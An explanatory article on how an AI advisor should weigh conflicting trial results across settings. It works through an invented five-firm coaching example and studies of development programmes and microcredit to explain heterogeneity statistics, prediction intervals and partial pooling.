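# Should AI advisors give pooled or context-specific recommendations when evidence conflicts across settings?

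## What is an AI advisor being asked when studies disagree?

An organisation considering a new programme, such as a training course or a change in working hours, can often find several studies of it, but they often disagree. The programme raised performance in some places, changed nothing in others and occasionally did harm. A manager may now take the problem to an AI advisor, a general-purpose AI model that answers questions in ordinary language. The advisor can recommend what works best on average, recommend what seems best for this organisation, or describe how the results vary and leave the choice to the manager. Because one model advises many organisations, its usual approach works as a policy, and a mistake in that policy recurs whenever clients ask the same kind of question.

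In an invented example, five firms, A to E, each tested a coaching programme for line managers, the people who directly supervise staff, and measured how much it changed output. Coaching takes money and managers' time, so adopting it is worthwhile only if output rises by more than 1 percent, the break-even effect.

| Firm | Estimated effect on output | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Position relative to break-even (1%) |
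|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8% | 2 | +4 to +12 | above |
| B | +6% | 2 | +2 to +10 | above |
| C | +2% | 2 | −2 to +6 | on both sides |
| D | −3% | 2 | −7 to +1 | at or below |
| E | +7% | 2 | +3 to +11 | above |

A sixth firm, which has not run a trial, asks an AI advisor whether to adopt the programme. The five results average 4 percent, comfortably above break-even. But one of the five firms seems to have lost output, and the sixth firm does not know whether it is more like that one or the others.

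### Effects, trials and standard errors

A programme's effect is the difference between an outcome with the programme and what that outcome would have been without it. If teams with coached managers at firm A produced 108 units for every 100 they would have produced without the coaching, the effect is 8 percent. Nobody can observe the 100, because these teams' managers were coached. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and describe random assignment as the usual way around it.

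In a randomised trial, chance decides which managers receive coaching. With enough managers, the two groups are alike in everything else, including things no one thought to measure, so the difference in their output estimates the effect of coaching. In *A philosopher’s view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2011) explains that if a trial meets its own conditions, the treatment must have caused the outcome in some members of the group, though not necessarily all. Firm A's 8 percent is an average, which could include large gains for some managers and losses for others.

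An effect is also specific to the outcome measured. *Impacts of adopting a new management practice* (2023) describes a trial of manager coaching in 62 small and medium-sized English companies. The trial's primary aim was to change how managers behave, and the trained managers did adopt more of the coaching style. A firm that cares about output still needs evidence that this change in behaviour increases output.

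Every trial's estimate depends partly on chance. If firm A had drawn its two groups again, the coached group would have had a slightly different mix of strong and weak managers, and the estimate might have been 6 or 9. The standard error measures how much estimates typically vary for this reason. About 95 percent of the time, an estimate falls within two standard errors of the true effect, which is why the intervals in the table extend 4 points either side of each estimate. Firm C's estimate of 2 is therefore consistent with both a true effect below break-even and one well above it.

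### Settings and moderators

A setting is the place, organisation, population and period in which someone tries a programme or would use it. Period is the easiest to overlook. *Does a Flexibility/Support Organizational Initiative Improve High-Tech Employees’ Well-Being?* (2016) reports a trial with 867 information technology workers at one company. The programme, STAR, gave them more control over their working time and more support from supervisors for their personal lives. Partway through, the company announced a merger. Among workers surveyed early, STAR reduced burnout, stress and psychological distress over twelve months; among those surveyed later, the researchers found few effects. The company and programme were the same, but the period differed, so these were two settings. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that employees who were starting STAR when they learned of the merger often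 asked whether STAR would last.

A feature of a setting or its people that changes the size or sign of an effect is a moderator. Economists usually write it as an interaction. In the simplest model of Vivalt (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation*, the outcome Y for person j is

Y<sub>j</sub> = α + βT<sub>j</sub> + δC<sub>j</sub> + γT<sub>j</sub>C<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>j</sub>

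where T is 1 for people who receive the programme and 0 for the rest, C is the contextual feature, and ε is everything else. The effect of the programme is then β + γC. Suppose C is 1 in firms where line managers may rearrange their teams' work and 0 elsewhere, with β = 1 and γ = 6. Coaching raises output by 7 percent in the first kind of firm and by 1 percent in the second. A researcher who studies only one kind of firm sees a single number and has no way to split it into its parts.

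Moderators can be traits of the people taking part. Kossek, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Caring for the elderly at work and home*, tested a programme of supervisor support and job control in 30 nursing facilities. They found no overall improvement in stress or distress, but the programme helped staff who also looked after relatives at home more than staff without such duties. The closest real counterpart to the five-firm example is a trial by Adhvaryu, Murathanoglu and Nyshadham (2022), who randomised training among production line supervisors at a large garment firm. Productivity on the trained supervisors' lines rose by 6 to 7 percent relative to the others. The entire average gain came from supervisors whom middle managers had given low recommendations for training, while those recommended most strongly gained nothing. A firm that copied the programme but trained only the supervisors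 its managers recommended most strongly could reasonably expect no gain.

Who delivers a programme can matter as much as who receives it. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* describes a trial in Kenya that randomly divided 192 primary schools into three equal groups. Schools in the first group received an extra teacher hired by a non-governmental organisation (NGO), schools in the second received one hired by the government, and schools in the third received none. Test scores rose in the NGO group but did not change, on average, in the government group, where the programme faced union opposition, late pay and weaker monitoring.

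The Kenyan result is unusually strong evidence because the study also randomised which employer each school got, so the difference between the two effects is itself an experimental finding. Nobody randomised the merger in the STAR study, so the early and late groups may have differed in other ways too. Likewise, each of the five trials gives sound evidence about coaching inside one firm, but nobody randomised the firms' size, staff turnover or industry. If D is the only firm with high turnover, its loss may be due to turnover, something else about D, or bad luck.

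Disagreement on this scale is common. Vivalt gathered evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, from school meals to microfinance, and compared results for the same programme and outcome. One study's estimate fell inside another's confidence interval only about 53 percent of the time. The median gap between a study's result and the mean for its group was 48 percent of that mean, and the average gap was 114 percent, though these figures mix outcomes on different scales. The five results in the invented coaching example differ from their mean of 4 points by an average of 3.6 points, or 90 percent of the mean, so the example is not extreme. Some of the spread in any such collection is due to chance, and the rest is heterogeneity, meaning real differences in effect between settings. In a later paper, *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020), Vivalt found a large amount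 of heterogeneity, and smaller effects where governments ran the programmes.

### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us"

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting in which researchers obtained it. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* describes the standard worry, which is whether we can learn anything about the wider public from laboratory experiments on college students. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, divide external validity into four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. A finding may generalize well along one dimension and poorly along another. Coaching might suit the sixth firm's managers but still fail because the firm buys a cut-down version of it.

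Findley and colleagues distinguish between generalisability, which concerns inference from a sample to the population it came from, and transportability, which concerns inference to a different population and is usually harder. If someone had drawn firms A to E at random from a list that included the sixth firm, the advisor would face a problem of generalisability. But firms that volunteer for trials rarely come from such a draw, so the advisor mostly faces a problem of transportability.

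Cartwright distinguishes the claim a trial supports, "it works somewhere", from the claim a decision-maker needs, "it will work for us". More trials help if they come from varied places and there is reason to think the result will hold in new ones, but no number of trials can establish the second claim alone. The client must also have the conditions the programme relies on, and nothing strong enough to cancel its effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of AI tools, similarly treats a single study as evidence about one specific combination of people, task and technology.

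### Reporting, estimating and recommending

A client who asks "Does the coaching work, and should we adopt it?" is asking the advisor to do three separate things. The first is to report the evidence, which here is five trials with four positive estimates and one negative, each with a standard error of 2. Anyone can check that report against the studies. The second is to predict the effect at the client's own firm, with a range around the estimate. No one has studied that firm, so only a trial there could test the prediction. The third is to recommend an action, which depends on facts that no coaching trial contains, such as what the programme would cost the firm, what else the money could buy and how large a loss the firm could survive.

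Some institutions deliberately separate interpreting evidence from recommending what to do. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, tells its authors to interpret the evidence so that it can inform decisions. It also tells them not to recommend how people should use a treatment, because the advice may not fit readers' different settings and circumstances. Authors may instead point out what a reader would need to weigh, such as costs or differing levels of risk.

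Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) separate estimating from recommending just as firmly in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*. Their method uses microcredit trials in several countries to bound the likely effect in a country they have held out. They note that a policy decision also requires "a welfare criterion and a stance toward ambiguity", meaning a measure of what counts as better and a rule for acting when the range of possible effects is wide. If the advisor's range for the sixth firm ran from −2 to +10 percent, the firm might adopt if it had ample reserves or refuse if it were close to bankruptcy, and either choice would be consistent with the evidence.

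An advisor can pool when summarizing the evidence and be specific when making a recommendation. Medical guideline panels do this routinely. GRADE, a widely used system for moving from evidence to recommendations, borrows the motto "globalize the evidence, localize the decisions". *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) explains that summaries of the evidence should ideally look much the same wherever people will use them, while recommendations also depend on resources and on what patients value. One panel had to state how many serious stomach or bowel bleeds a typical patient would accept to prevent one stroke, and it answered three. Trials of blood-thinning drugs can measure the strokes and the bleeds, but panels need another source for how patients weigh one against the other.

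The same combinations can arise in the coaching example. Suppose the advisor uses the pooled estimate, an average of 4 percent, for two clients. One breaks even at 1 percent and should adopt coaching. The other, whose managers are spread over remote sites, breaks even at 5 percent and should not. Or suppose the advisor makes separate estimates of 3 percent and 7 percent for two clients who both break even at 1 percent. If those estimates are reliable, both clients should adopt. An advisor can also list all five results and then write "adopt, since the average is positive". That answer is specific in its reporting but pooled in its recommendation. It also skips the middle act, because it assumes, without giving a reason, that the sixth firm will do about as well as the average firm.

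### Three candidate policies

An advisor that must answer the sixth firm has three broad policies open to it.

Pooled advice gives every organisation the same recommendation, based on the average effect. Current AI models often come close to this, giving much the same answer whatever the client's setting. A client that resembles firm D would then lose output by following advice that suits the average firm. This is why Cochrane's standards require authors to take variation between results into account, particularly when effects differ in direction.

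Context-specific advice rests on the effect the advisor expects in the client's own setting. The advisor risks mistaking noise for a pattern and telling the sixth firm to decline because it shares some irrelevant trait with firm D. The same standards include a warning against a similar error, over-interpreting subgroups.

The advisor can also set out the five results, and perhaps the features that might explain why they differ, without recommending anything. The client is then left with the hardest step, turning five conflicting trials into one decision, and may have asked for advice because it could not do that alone.

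## How can real differences between settings be told from chance?

Even if a programme had the same effect everywhere, five trials of it would produce five different estimates. Suppose coaching truly raised output by 4 percent at each of firms A to E. If each estimate had a standard error of 2 points, the highest and lowest would differ by nearly 5 points on average through chance alone. In the example, the gap between firms A and D is 11 points, which looks too large to be chance. But judging by eye becomes unreliable when trials differ in precision. Researchers conducting a meta-analysis, which combines studies statistically, therefore calculate Q, tau-squared and I-squared.

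### Q, tau-squared and I-squared

Researchers use Q to test whether chance alone could explain the differences between results. They take each study's distance from the pooled estimate, square it, divide by the squared standard error, and add up the answers:

Q = Σ (y<sub>i</sub> − M)² / SE<sub>i</sub>²

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the estimate from study i, and M is the pooled estimate, which gives more weight to more precise studies. The five coaching trials are equally precise, so M is the plain average, 4. The firms' estimates differ from it by 4, 2, −2, −7 and 3. Their squares add up to 82, and dividing by 4 gives Q = 20.5. If all five true effects were the same, Q would average 4, its degrees of freedom (the number of studies minus one). Chance alone would then produce a Q of 20.5 or more only about four times in 10,000.

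Tau-squared (τ²) is the variance of the true effects between settings. The variance of the five estimates is 82 divided by 4, or 20.5. (Q is also 20.5, but only because the squared standard error and the degrees of freedom both happen to be 4.) Chance within each trial accounts for 2² = 4 of the variance of the estimates, leaving τ² = 16.5. Its square root, about 4.1 points, is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects. The usual methods for estimating τ² give the same answer here because the trials are equally precise. When precision differs, the subtraction needs weights, and statisticians disagree about the best method.

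I-squared (I²) is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from heterogeneity. For the coaching trials it is 16.5 / 20.5, or about 80 percent. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), the current chapter on the subject in Cochrane's handbook, gives a rough guide in which 75 to 100 percent is "considerable" heterogeneity, but warns against relying on such thresholds, particularly when there are few studies.

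People often misread I² as a measure of how much effects differ. If the five firms had reported the same estimates with standard errors of 4, chance would account for 16 of the variance of 20.5, and I² would be only 22 percent. With standard errors of 5, the estimate of τ² would be zero. Five very large trials with standard errors of 0.2 and results of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 percent would give an I² of about 94 percent, although coaching would comfortably pay for itself at every firm. Vivalt argues for using τ², which is in squared units of the effect, to predict how a similar programme would do in another setting.

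### Three intervals around one average

An advisor could truthfully report the coaching average of 4 percent with any of three intervals, and each would give a client a very different impression.

| 95% interval | Standard deviation used | Range (% of output) | What the range is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | √(4 / 5) = 0.89 | 2.2 to 5.8 | the one true effect, if all firms share it |
| Random-effects | √(20.5 / 5) = 2.02 | 0.0 to 8.0 | the average true effect across firms like these |
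| Prediction | √(16.5 + 4.1) = 4.54 | −10.4 to 18.4 | the true effect at one new, comparable firm |

The common-effect interval, which many authors call fixed-effect, ignores heterogeneity. Given Q, a single shared effect is implausible here, so the interval is too narrow. Deeks and colleagues point out that the resulting estimate may describe an effect that exists in no population. This mistake used to be common even among specialists. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model and found potentially moderate or large heterogeneity in 26 of them.

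A random-effects analysis assumes that true effects vary from setting to setting, usually along a normal curve, and estimates the centre of that curve. The interval around this estimate shows how precisely researchers know the centre, so it narrows as trials accumulate. If 100 firms had varied as much as these five, the interval would run from 3.1 to 4.9 percent, but the effect at a new firm could still easily be anywhere from about −4 to 12 percent.

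The client wants to know about that new firm, so the prediction interval is the one that answers the question, provided the firm is comparable to those studied. The formula is

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

where SE(M) is the standard error of the random-effects average and t is a multiplier that grows when studies are few. Conventions for t differ. The range in the table uses 3 degrees of freedom, the number of studies minus two, which makes t 3.18. Deeks and colleagues now use the number of studies minus one, which gives −8.6 to 16.6. Cochrane's software, RevMan, uses 1.96 under its default settings, which gives −4.9 to 12.9. The choice matters less than it seems to, because under all three conventions the chance that the sixth firm's effect falls below its 1 percent break-even is roughly one in four.

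Even the average is less certain than it appears in the table, because the random-effects interval treats τ² as known. In cases like this one, RevMan prompts users to switch to a method that allows for error in τ². For coaching, that method gives an interval from −1.6 to 9.6 percent.

### Why five trials say little about the spread

Estimating a spread precisely takes far more data than estimating an average. Nearly all the evidence of heterogeneity in the example comes from firm D's trial. Without it, the estimate of τ² falls from 16.5 to 2.9, I² falls from 80 to 42 percent, and Q is no longer unusual, since chance would produce one as large about 16 percent of the time. With all five firms, a standard 95 percent interval for τ² runs from 3.4 to 165, so the true effects could have a standard deviation anywhere from 1.8 to 12.9 points. The firms very probably differ, but nobody could tell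 from these trials whether the differences are modest or very large.

Uncertainty about τ² affects the prediction interval. Deeks and colleagues encourage researchers to report one when they have a reasonable number of studies, such as five or more, but warn that with few studies it can look "spuriously wide or spuriously narrow". The coaching example barely has enough studies, and the top of its interval, 18.4 percent, is more than twice the best result any firm obtained. An advisor could fairly tell the client that a loss is quite possible but that the interval's exact limits are not very reliable.

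Q also misses real differences when studies are few or small. Deeks and colleagues therefore say that a non-significant result is not evidence that effects are the same, and that authors should never use the test to choose between a common-effect and a random-effects analysis.

A large Q can also arise for reasons unrelated to the studies' settings. Firm D may have measured output differently or lost track of many of its coached managers. Deeks and colleagues call such differences methodological diversity and say that in practice they are very hard to separate from real differences in effect. They recommend first checking the data for plain errors. They also advise against dropping an outlying study because of its result, since almost any study has some feature that sets it apart. It is better to show the analysis with and without that study.

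### Whether the differences matter

Variation beyond chance may still not change a decision, so the current GRADE guidance for medical panels gives statistics a secondary role. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) tell reviewers to first check a plot of the results for how far apart the estimates are and how much their confidence intervals overlap. If the studies clearly disagree, reviewers then check whether the estimates fall on different sides of a threshold that matters. If a substantial share fall on each side, and no credible subgroup difference explains the split, reviewers lower their rating of how certain the evidence is.

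Their example is a set of 13 trials of a local painkiller injected during knee replacement surgery. I² was high, at about 95 percent, but 12 of the 13 trials found less pain with the injection, so a panel asking only whether it helps has no serious inconsistency to report. A panel might instead ask whether the injection reduces pain by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, the smallest change it thinks patients would care about. Eight trials reach that threshold and five don't, so the panel should lower its rating.

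The same reasoning applies to the coaching trials. Firm D's interval does not overlap with those of A, B or E, so the disagreement is real enough to consider. Four of the five estimates are favourable for a client that breaks even at 1 percent, but only three are for a client that breaks even at 5 percent, so the answer for the second client is much less certain.

Some researchers have tried basing the certainty rating on the prediction interval instead. *Simultaneous evaluation of the imprecision and inconsistency* compared this with the usual approach and found the same rating in 59 percent of meta-analyses, lower certainty in 27 percent and higher certainty in 14 percent. An advisor that switched to prediction intervals would therefore sound more cautious on balance, even though the evidence was the same.

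### How much effects vary in practice

The broadest evidence on how well one study predicts another comes from Vivalt's work on development programmes. According to *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, her 2020 article drew on 15,024 estimates from 635 papers. For the median pairing of programme and outcome, a prediction based on a similar study had the right sign 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Naive predictions of the size of the effect were typically off by about 249 percent.

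These figures depend on the details of the analysis. In slides from 2019, Vivalt had put the first at 67 percent and the second at 215 percent. The slides also show that some programmes' effects are much easier to predict than others'. Predictions of the sign were right at least 90 percent of the time for only a few pairings of programme and outcome, such as bed nets and malaria, or cash transfers conditional on schooling and school enrolment. For microfinance and financial literacy training, they were barely better than chance for most outcomes.

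Vivalt attributed only 9 percent of the observed variation to sampling error. That figure covers many programmes and may not hold for a particular one. For example, *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015) found that much of the apparent variation across seven microcredit trials was due to chance.

Part of the variation follows a pattern. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or NGOs, even when Vivalt controlled for sample size. In the slides, the gap is about 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations. Since nobody assigned programmes to governments at random, the gap could partly reflect which programmes governments take on. Still, a client planning to deliver a programme through a large bureaucracy has reason to expect a smaller effect than average.

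According to Vivalt's published abstract, study characteristics can reduce the unexplained heterogeneity appreciably. The slides give some reason for caution, because Vivalt picked the single best-fitting characteristic for each programme and outcome. That characteristic cut τ² by about 70 percent for deworming and children's weight-for-height, which had only five studies, but by about 20 percent for conditional cash transfers and enrolment, which had 36. With five studies and several characteristics to choose from, one will often fit well by chance.

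Researchers can learn more when one trial uses the same design and outcome at many sites. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* (2024) presents methods for trials in which each site is too small to give a precise result. In its application to employment, the average gain was about 2 percentage points, while the standard deviation across sites, after removing chance variation, was 8 to 9 points. An advisor that reported only the average would hide that the programme produced large gains at some sites and probably reduced employment at others.

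A trial in Honduras shows how the same kind of correction can shrink the apparent differences. Hoshino (2026), in *Identifying and Measuring Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity across Sites through Within-Site Randomization*, reanalysed data from the trial, which tested a programme that gave poor households productive assets, training and coaching. The trial randomised households within each of 40 villages, and 1,529 households had usable consumption data. Each village's estimate was noisy because it rested on an average of fewer than 40 households.

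The variance of the village effects was 0.04745 before correction, in squared units of log consumption. It fell to 0.00745 after Hoshino subtracted the part due to sampling households, so about 84 percent of the apparent variation was sampling noise. The standard deviation fell from roughly 22 percent of consumption to roughly 9 percent.

Hoshino also estimated how much of the variation two village characteristics, population and distance, could explain:

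| Variation in village effects | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by population and distance | 0.00664 | 0.00463 |
| Unexplained | 0.04081 | 0.00282 |
| Total | 0.04745 | 0.00745 |
| Explained share | 14.0% | 62.1% |

The explained share of the variation rose even though the explained amount fell, because most of the variation that had seemed unexplained was noise. An analyst who skipped the correction would conclude that village characteristics hardly matter and that one village's results are little help in predicting another's.

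The estimate that 62.1 percent of the variation is explained is very uncertain. Hoshino's approximate 95 percent bounds run from almost zero to 0.033 for the explained part and from zero to 0.058 for the unexplained part. Allowing the effect of population to depend on distance lowered the explained share to 49.5 percent. Making a model more flexible cannot lower the true share of variation it explains, so the drop indicates how imprecise both estimates are.

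Hoshino also proves that some trial designs cannot reveal this kind of variation. Suppose half of all villages would be poor and half well off without a programme, and the split would be the same with it. The programme may have changed nothing, or it may have made every poor village well off and every well-off village poor. If researchers treat some whole villages and leave others untreated, both possibilities produce the same data, however many villages take part. To tell them apart, researchers need treated and untreated people in the same village. The five coaching trials meet this condition because each firm coached some of its managers and not others.

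### Why counting significant results misleads

Vote counting, or counting how many studies found a statistically significant effect, is a shortcut that can mislead. Firms A, B and E found significant gains from coaching, while C and D found no significant effect, so an advisor using this method might report that coaching "worked in three firms out of five".

This summary puts C and D in the same category, although C's estimate is positive, D's is negative, and C's interval includes the overall average of 4. More seriously, identical effects would usually produce a mixed count too. If coaching raised output by exactly 4 percent everywhere, a trial with a standard error of 2 would find a significant effect only about 52 percent of the time, and five such trials would give a mixed count about 94 percent of the time. The count therefore gives almost no information about whether the firms differ.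 It also ignores the size of the effect. A very large trial could find a significant gain of 0.3 percent, which would count as a success although it is well short of break-even.

The 2014 draft of Vivalt's paper included a count of this kind. In the average group of studies of one programme and outcome, 37 percent of results were positive and significant, 58 percent were insignificant and 5 percent were negative and significant. Small trials would produce many insignificant results even if the programmes worked, so the count cannot show that most of these programmes fail most of the time.

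### Studies that never appear

These calculations include only the studies an advisor can find. If researchers and journals prefer striking results, the missing studies distort both the average and the spread. Suppose only the firms with significant results had published. The advisor would see A, B and E, with an average of 7 percent instead of 4. Q would be 0.5 on 2 degrees of freedom, and the estimates of τ² and I² would both be zero. Without the two discouraging results, the evidence would look stronger and more consistent.

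Selective publication can also create differences that do not exist. Imagine that coaching raises output by 2 percent everywhere, but small firms run smaller trials. Estimates from large trials are about 2 percent. Small trials with a standard error of 3 percentage points reach significance only if they find an effect of about 6 percent or more, and those that do will average around 7 percent. An advisor comparing the published trials might wrongly conclude that coaching works better in small firms.

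In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared 126 trials run by two American "nudge units" with nudge trials published in academic journals. Nudges are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice. As *Generalisability* reports, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. Using a model, DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

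The problem may be milder in other fields. In *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, Vivalt reported surprisingly little evidence of bias in development research, particularly in randomised trials, although smaller studies tended to find larger effects. Publication bias could explain this pattern if researchers prefer to report large effects, but Vivalt also suggested that smaller studies might be better targeted, or that researchers might choose to evaluate programmes they expect to do well.

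Analysts look for this pattern with a funnel plot, which plots each study's estimate against its precision. If the less precise studies lean to one side, some results may be missing. Deeks and colleagues note that a random-effects analysis then makes the problem worse, because it gives small studies relatively more weight than a common-effect analysis does. A funnel plot would not help with the coaching trials, because they all have the same standard error.

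## How much should a setting's own data count against evidence from elsewhere?

Suppose the sixth firm runs its own trial of coaching and output falls by an estimated 3 percent, whereas the other five firms saw an average gain of 4 percent. The best estimate of coaching's effect at the sixth firm usually lies between these two figures. Its position depends on how precise the firm's trial was and how much true effects vary from firm to firm. Statisticians call it full pooling when an advisor recommends whatever works on average, and no pooling when it uses only the firm's own result.

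### Partial pooling

The usual model for this problem comes from a 1981 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin on experiments run in parallel at several sites. It has two levels:

y<sub>k</sub> ~ N(θ<sub>k</sub>, SE<sub>k</sub>²)

θ<sub>k</sub> ~ N(M, τ²)

In the first line, the trial in setting k gives an estimate, y<sub>k</sub>, that varies by chance around that setting's true effect, θ<sub>k</sub>. In the second, the true effects vary around an average, M, with variance τ², which measures heterogeneity. The model is called normal-normal because both distributions are normal.

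The advisor then has two clues to the sixth firm's true effect. The firm's own trial typically misses it by SE, and the average typically misses it by τ. The best way to combine them is to weight each clue by the inverse of its variance, which gives the average a weight of

w = SE² / (SE² + τ²)

The partially pooled estimate is then w × M + (1 − w) × y.

Full pooling and no pooling are the two extremes of this formula. If τ² is zero, the average gets all the weight. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) explains that a policymaker in Ethiopia could then learn as much from a study in Mexico as from one in Ethiopia. As τ² becomes very large, the weight on the average falls towards zero, and the policymaker could learn almost nothing from even an excellent study in Mexico. An analyst who chooses either extreme assumes a value for τ² that the data could have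 helped to estimate.

The table applies the formula to the sixth firm, treating the average (4) and τ² (16.5) as known. One column is for a trial as precise as those at the other firms, and the other is for a trial about one-ninth the size, which would have a standard error three times as large.

| Sixth firm's trial result: −3% | Standard error 2 | Standard error 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the average | 20% | 69% |
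| Partially pooled estimate | −1.6% | +1.8% |
| Chance that the true effect exceeds break-even (1%) | 7% | 59% |
| Typical error using the firm's trial alone (points) | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Typical error using the average alone (points) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Typical error using partial pooling (points) | 1.8 | 3.4 |

After a 3 percent fall in output, the firm should decline coaching if the trial was the larger one but adopt it, by a narrow margin, if the trial was the smaller one. The advice switches at a standard error of about 4.7. A manager who had just watched output fall might find it hard to accept advice to adopt coaching, but a trial as small as the second could easily show a loss when the true effect is a gain.

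Partial pooling has the smallest typical error in both columns, but this is an average over many firms. If coaching reduces output by 3 percent at the sixth firm, small trials there would give a partially pooled estimate of a 1.8 percent increase on average, and the advisor would often wrongly recommend coaching. Anyone who uses the method accepts larger errors for unusual firms in return for smaller errors overall.

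Strictly, the sixth result should revise both the average and τ². Uncertainty about the average matters little here, since allowing for it changes the two estimates to −1.9 and +1.5. Uncertainty about τ² matters more, because its 95 percent interval runs from 3.4 to 165. The larger trial's estimate stays below break-even across that range, so the advice to decline is fairly secure. The smaller trial's estimate falls from 3.4 to −1.7 as τ² rises, and it drops below break-even once τ² exceeds 27, so the advice to adopt is much less secure.

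### Exchangeability

The model also assumes that the settings are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their labels would not change the joint distribution of the true effects. The advisor may believe that effects differ, and even have ideas about why, but before seeing the results must have no reason to expect a larger effect in one setting than in another.

Suppose the advisor knows that coaching helps only where line managers are allowed to rearrange their teams' work, and that the sixth firm forbids this. Moving the firm's estimate towards 4 percent would then be a mistake. The advisor should instead let the average depend on the moderator, so that the estimate moves towards the average for firms with the same rule. Exchangeability then has to hold only among those firms.

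This remedy needs enough settings to estimate what the moderator does. Meager had seven trials and at least seven features that might matter, so an ordinary regression could have fitted the results perfectly without explaining anything. Meager instead used a method that keeps each coefficient near zero unless the evidence for it is strong, and interpreted only the ranking of the predictors. Interest rates, loan size and whether lenders targeted women predicted differences in effects better than how researchers had randomised. This ranking is also tentative. In the 2016 working paper, *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, the interest rate and loan size were the two strongest predictors.

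Exchangeability also limits which clients an advisor can use the method for. Meager warns that the results may not apply to places where nobody could plausibly have run a randomised trial, and leaves policymakers to judge whether their setting is comparable. An advisor has to make the same judgement about a client's setting before using the formula.

### Seven trials of microcredit

Microcredit means small loans to poor households, often to help them start or expand a business. The seven trials took place in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. Interest rates ranged from 12 to 100 percent a year. Researchers randomised whole communities in five countries and individual loan applicants in the other two.

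Meager extended Rubin's model to use the records of individual households, and allowed effects to be larger or smaller where households are already better off. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible values for every unknown quantity and uses the data to revise them all together. Uncertainty about τ² therefore carries through to every other estimate. The coaching calculation leaves out this uncertainty because it uses a single value of τ². Meager defends estimating the spread in effects from only seven trials on the grounds that the alternative is to assume a value using no data at all.

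The table compares partial pooling with a simple pooled regression that assumes one common effect. Amounts are in dollars per two weeks, adjusted for local prices. "Temptation goods" include alcohol and tobacco.

| Outcome | Simple pooling (95% interval) | Partial pooling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Business profit | 7.3 (−1.8 to 16.3) | 6.8 (−3.0 to 24.5) |
| Business revenues | 22.5 (4.6 to 40.4) | 14.5 (−1.4 to 43.5) |
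| Spending on temptation goods | −0.6 (−1.1 to −0.2) | −0.8 (−3.3 to 1.3) |

The average gain in profit was about 7 dollars, which is small compared with a typical profit of 95 dollars in the control groups. Across the six outcomes Meager studied, simple pooling found statistically significant effects on two, revenues and temptation goods. Neither effect remained significant under partial pooling, because simple pooling had ignored heterogeneity. Meager writes that both new intervals comfortably include zero, which is fair for temptation goods. The interval for revenues only just includes zero, and a gain remains much more likely than a loss.

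Meager's best-known figure, that about 60 percent of the observed variation in effects was sampling variation, is an average over six outcomes and three measures of pooling, whose results differ considerably. The measure that matches the formula for w gave between 20 and 50 percent, depending on the outcome, and averaged about 42 percent. A measure that compares the spread of the countries' best estimates with the remaining uncertainty about them gave between 60 and 100 percent. Meager concludes that the trials predict one another reasonably well, but on the measure closest to the formula, a typical country's own trial should get at least as much weight as the average of all seven.

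The results show that similar effects can occur in very different places. Meager found almost no pooling for average profits, revenues and spending in the control groups because they differed so much between countries. An advisor should therefore not assume that a client's effect will be unusual just because the client's circumstances are unusual.

Most of the variation in effects came from the roughly 27 percent of households that already ran a business before microcredit expanded. The average effect on profit was larger for these households but varied widely, while for other households it was close to zero in every country. In the working paper, the extra effect of already having a business ranged from a loss of 22 dollars to a gain of 68 dollars per two weeks, with wide uncertainty around each figure. Researchers in the Indian trial had found a large, significant effect for households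 with existing businesses, but in some other countries the effect was negligible or apparently negative.

τ² can therefore differ between groups within the same programme. A lender that serves first-time entrepreneurs can rely heavily on the trials from other countries, which all suggest little or no extra profit. A lender that serves established businesses should give its own data much more weight, even though the average effect for its customers looks better.

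### When the local data may be biased

The sixth firm's trial was noisy, but it was randomised, so its estimate was as likely to be too high as too low. Many clients have no trial, only their ordinary records. Suppose the firm had offered coaching to any line manager who wanted it and later compared the coached teams with the rest. If the best managers volunteered, some of the difference would reflect their ability. A regression can adjust for traits in the records, such as experience, but not for ambition or talent that nobody recorded. A larger sample does not reduce the bias that remains.

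Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, argue that biased local evidence can still be a better guide than unbiased evidence from elsewhere. They compare the two by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true effect. For local records this is

bias² + SE²

For a pooled average from other settings, the corresponding sum is

τ² + Var(M)

where Var(M) is the squared standard error of the average. For coaching, the second sum is 16.5 + 4.1 = 20.6. If the firm's records give an estimate with a standard error of 2, the first sum is bias² + 4. The local records are therefore the better guide if their bias is below about 4.1 points. That is a generous allowance, because it is as large as the average effect of coaching. But if the records give a standard error of 6, they lose even with no bias at all, since 36 already exceeds 20.6.

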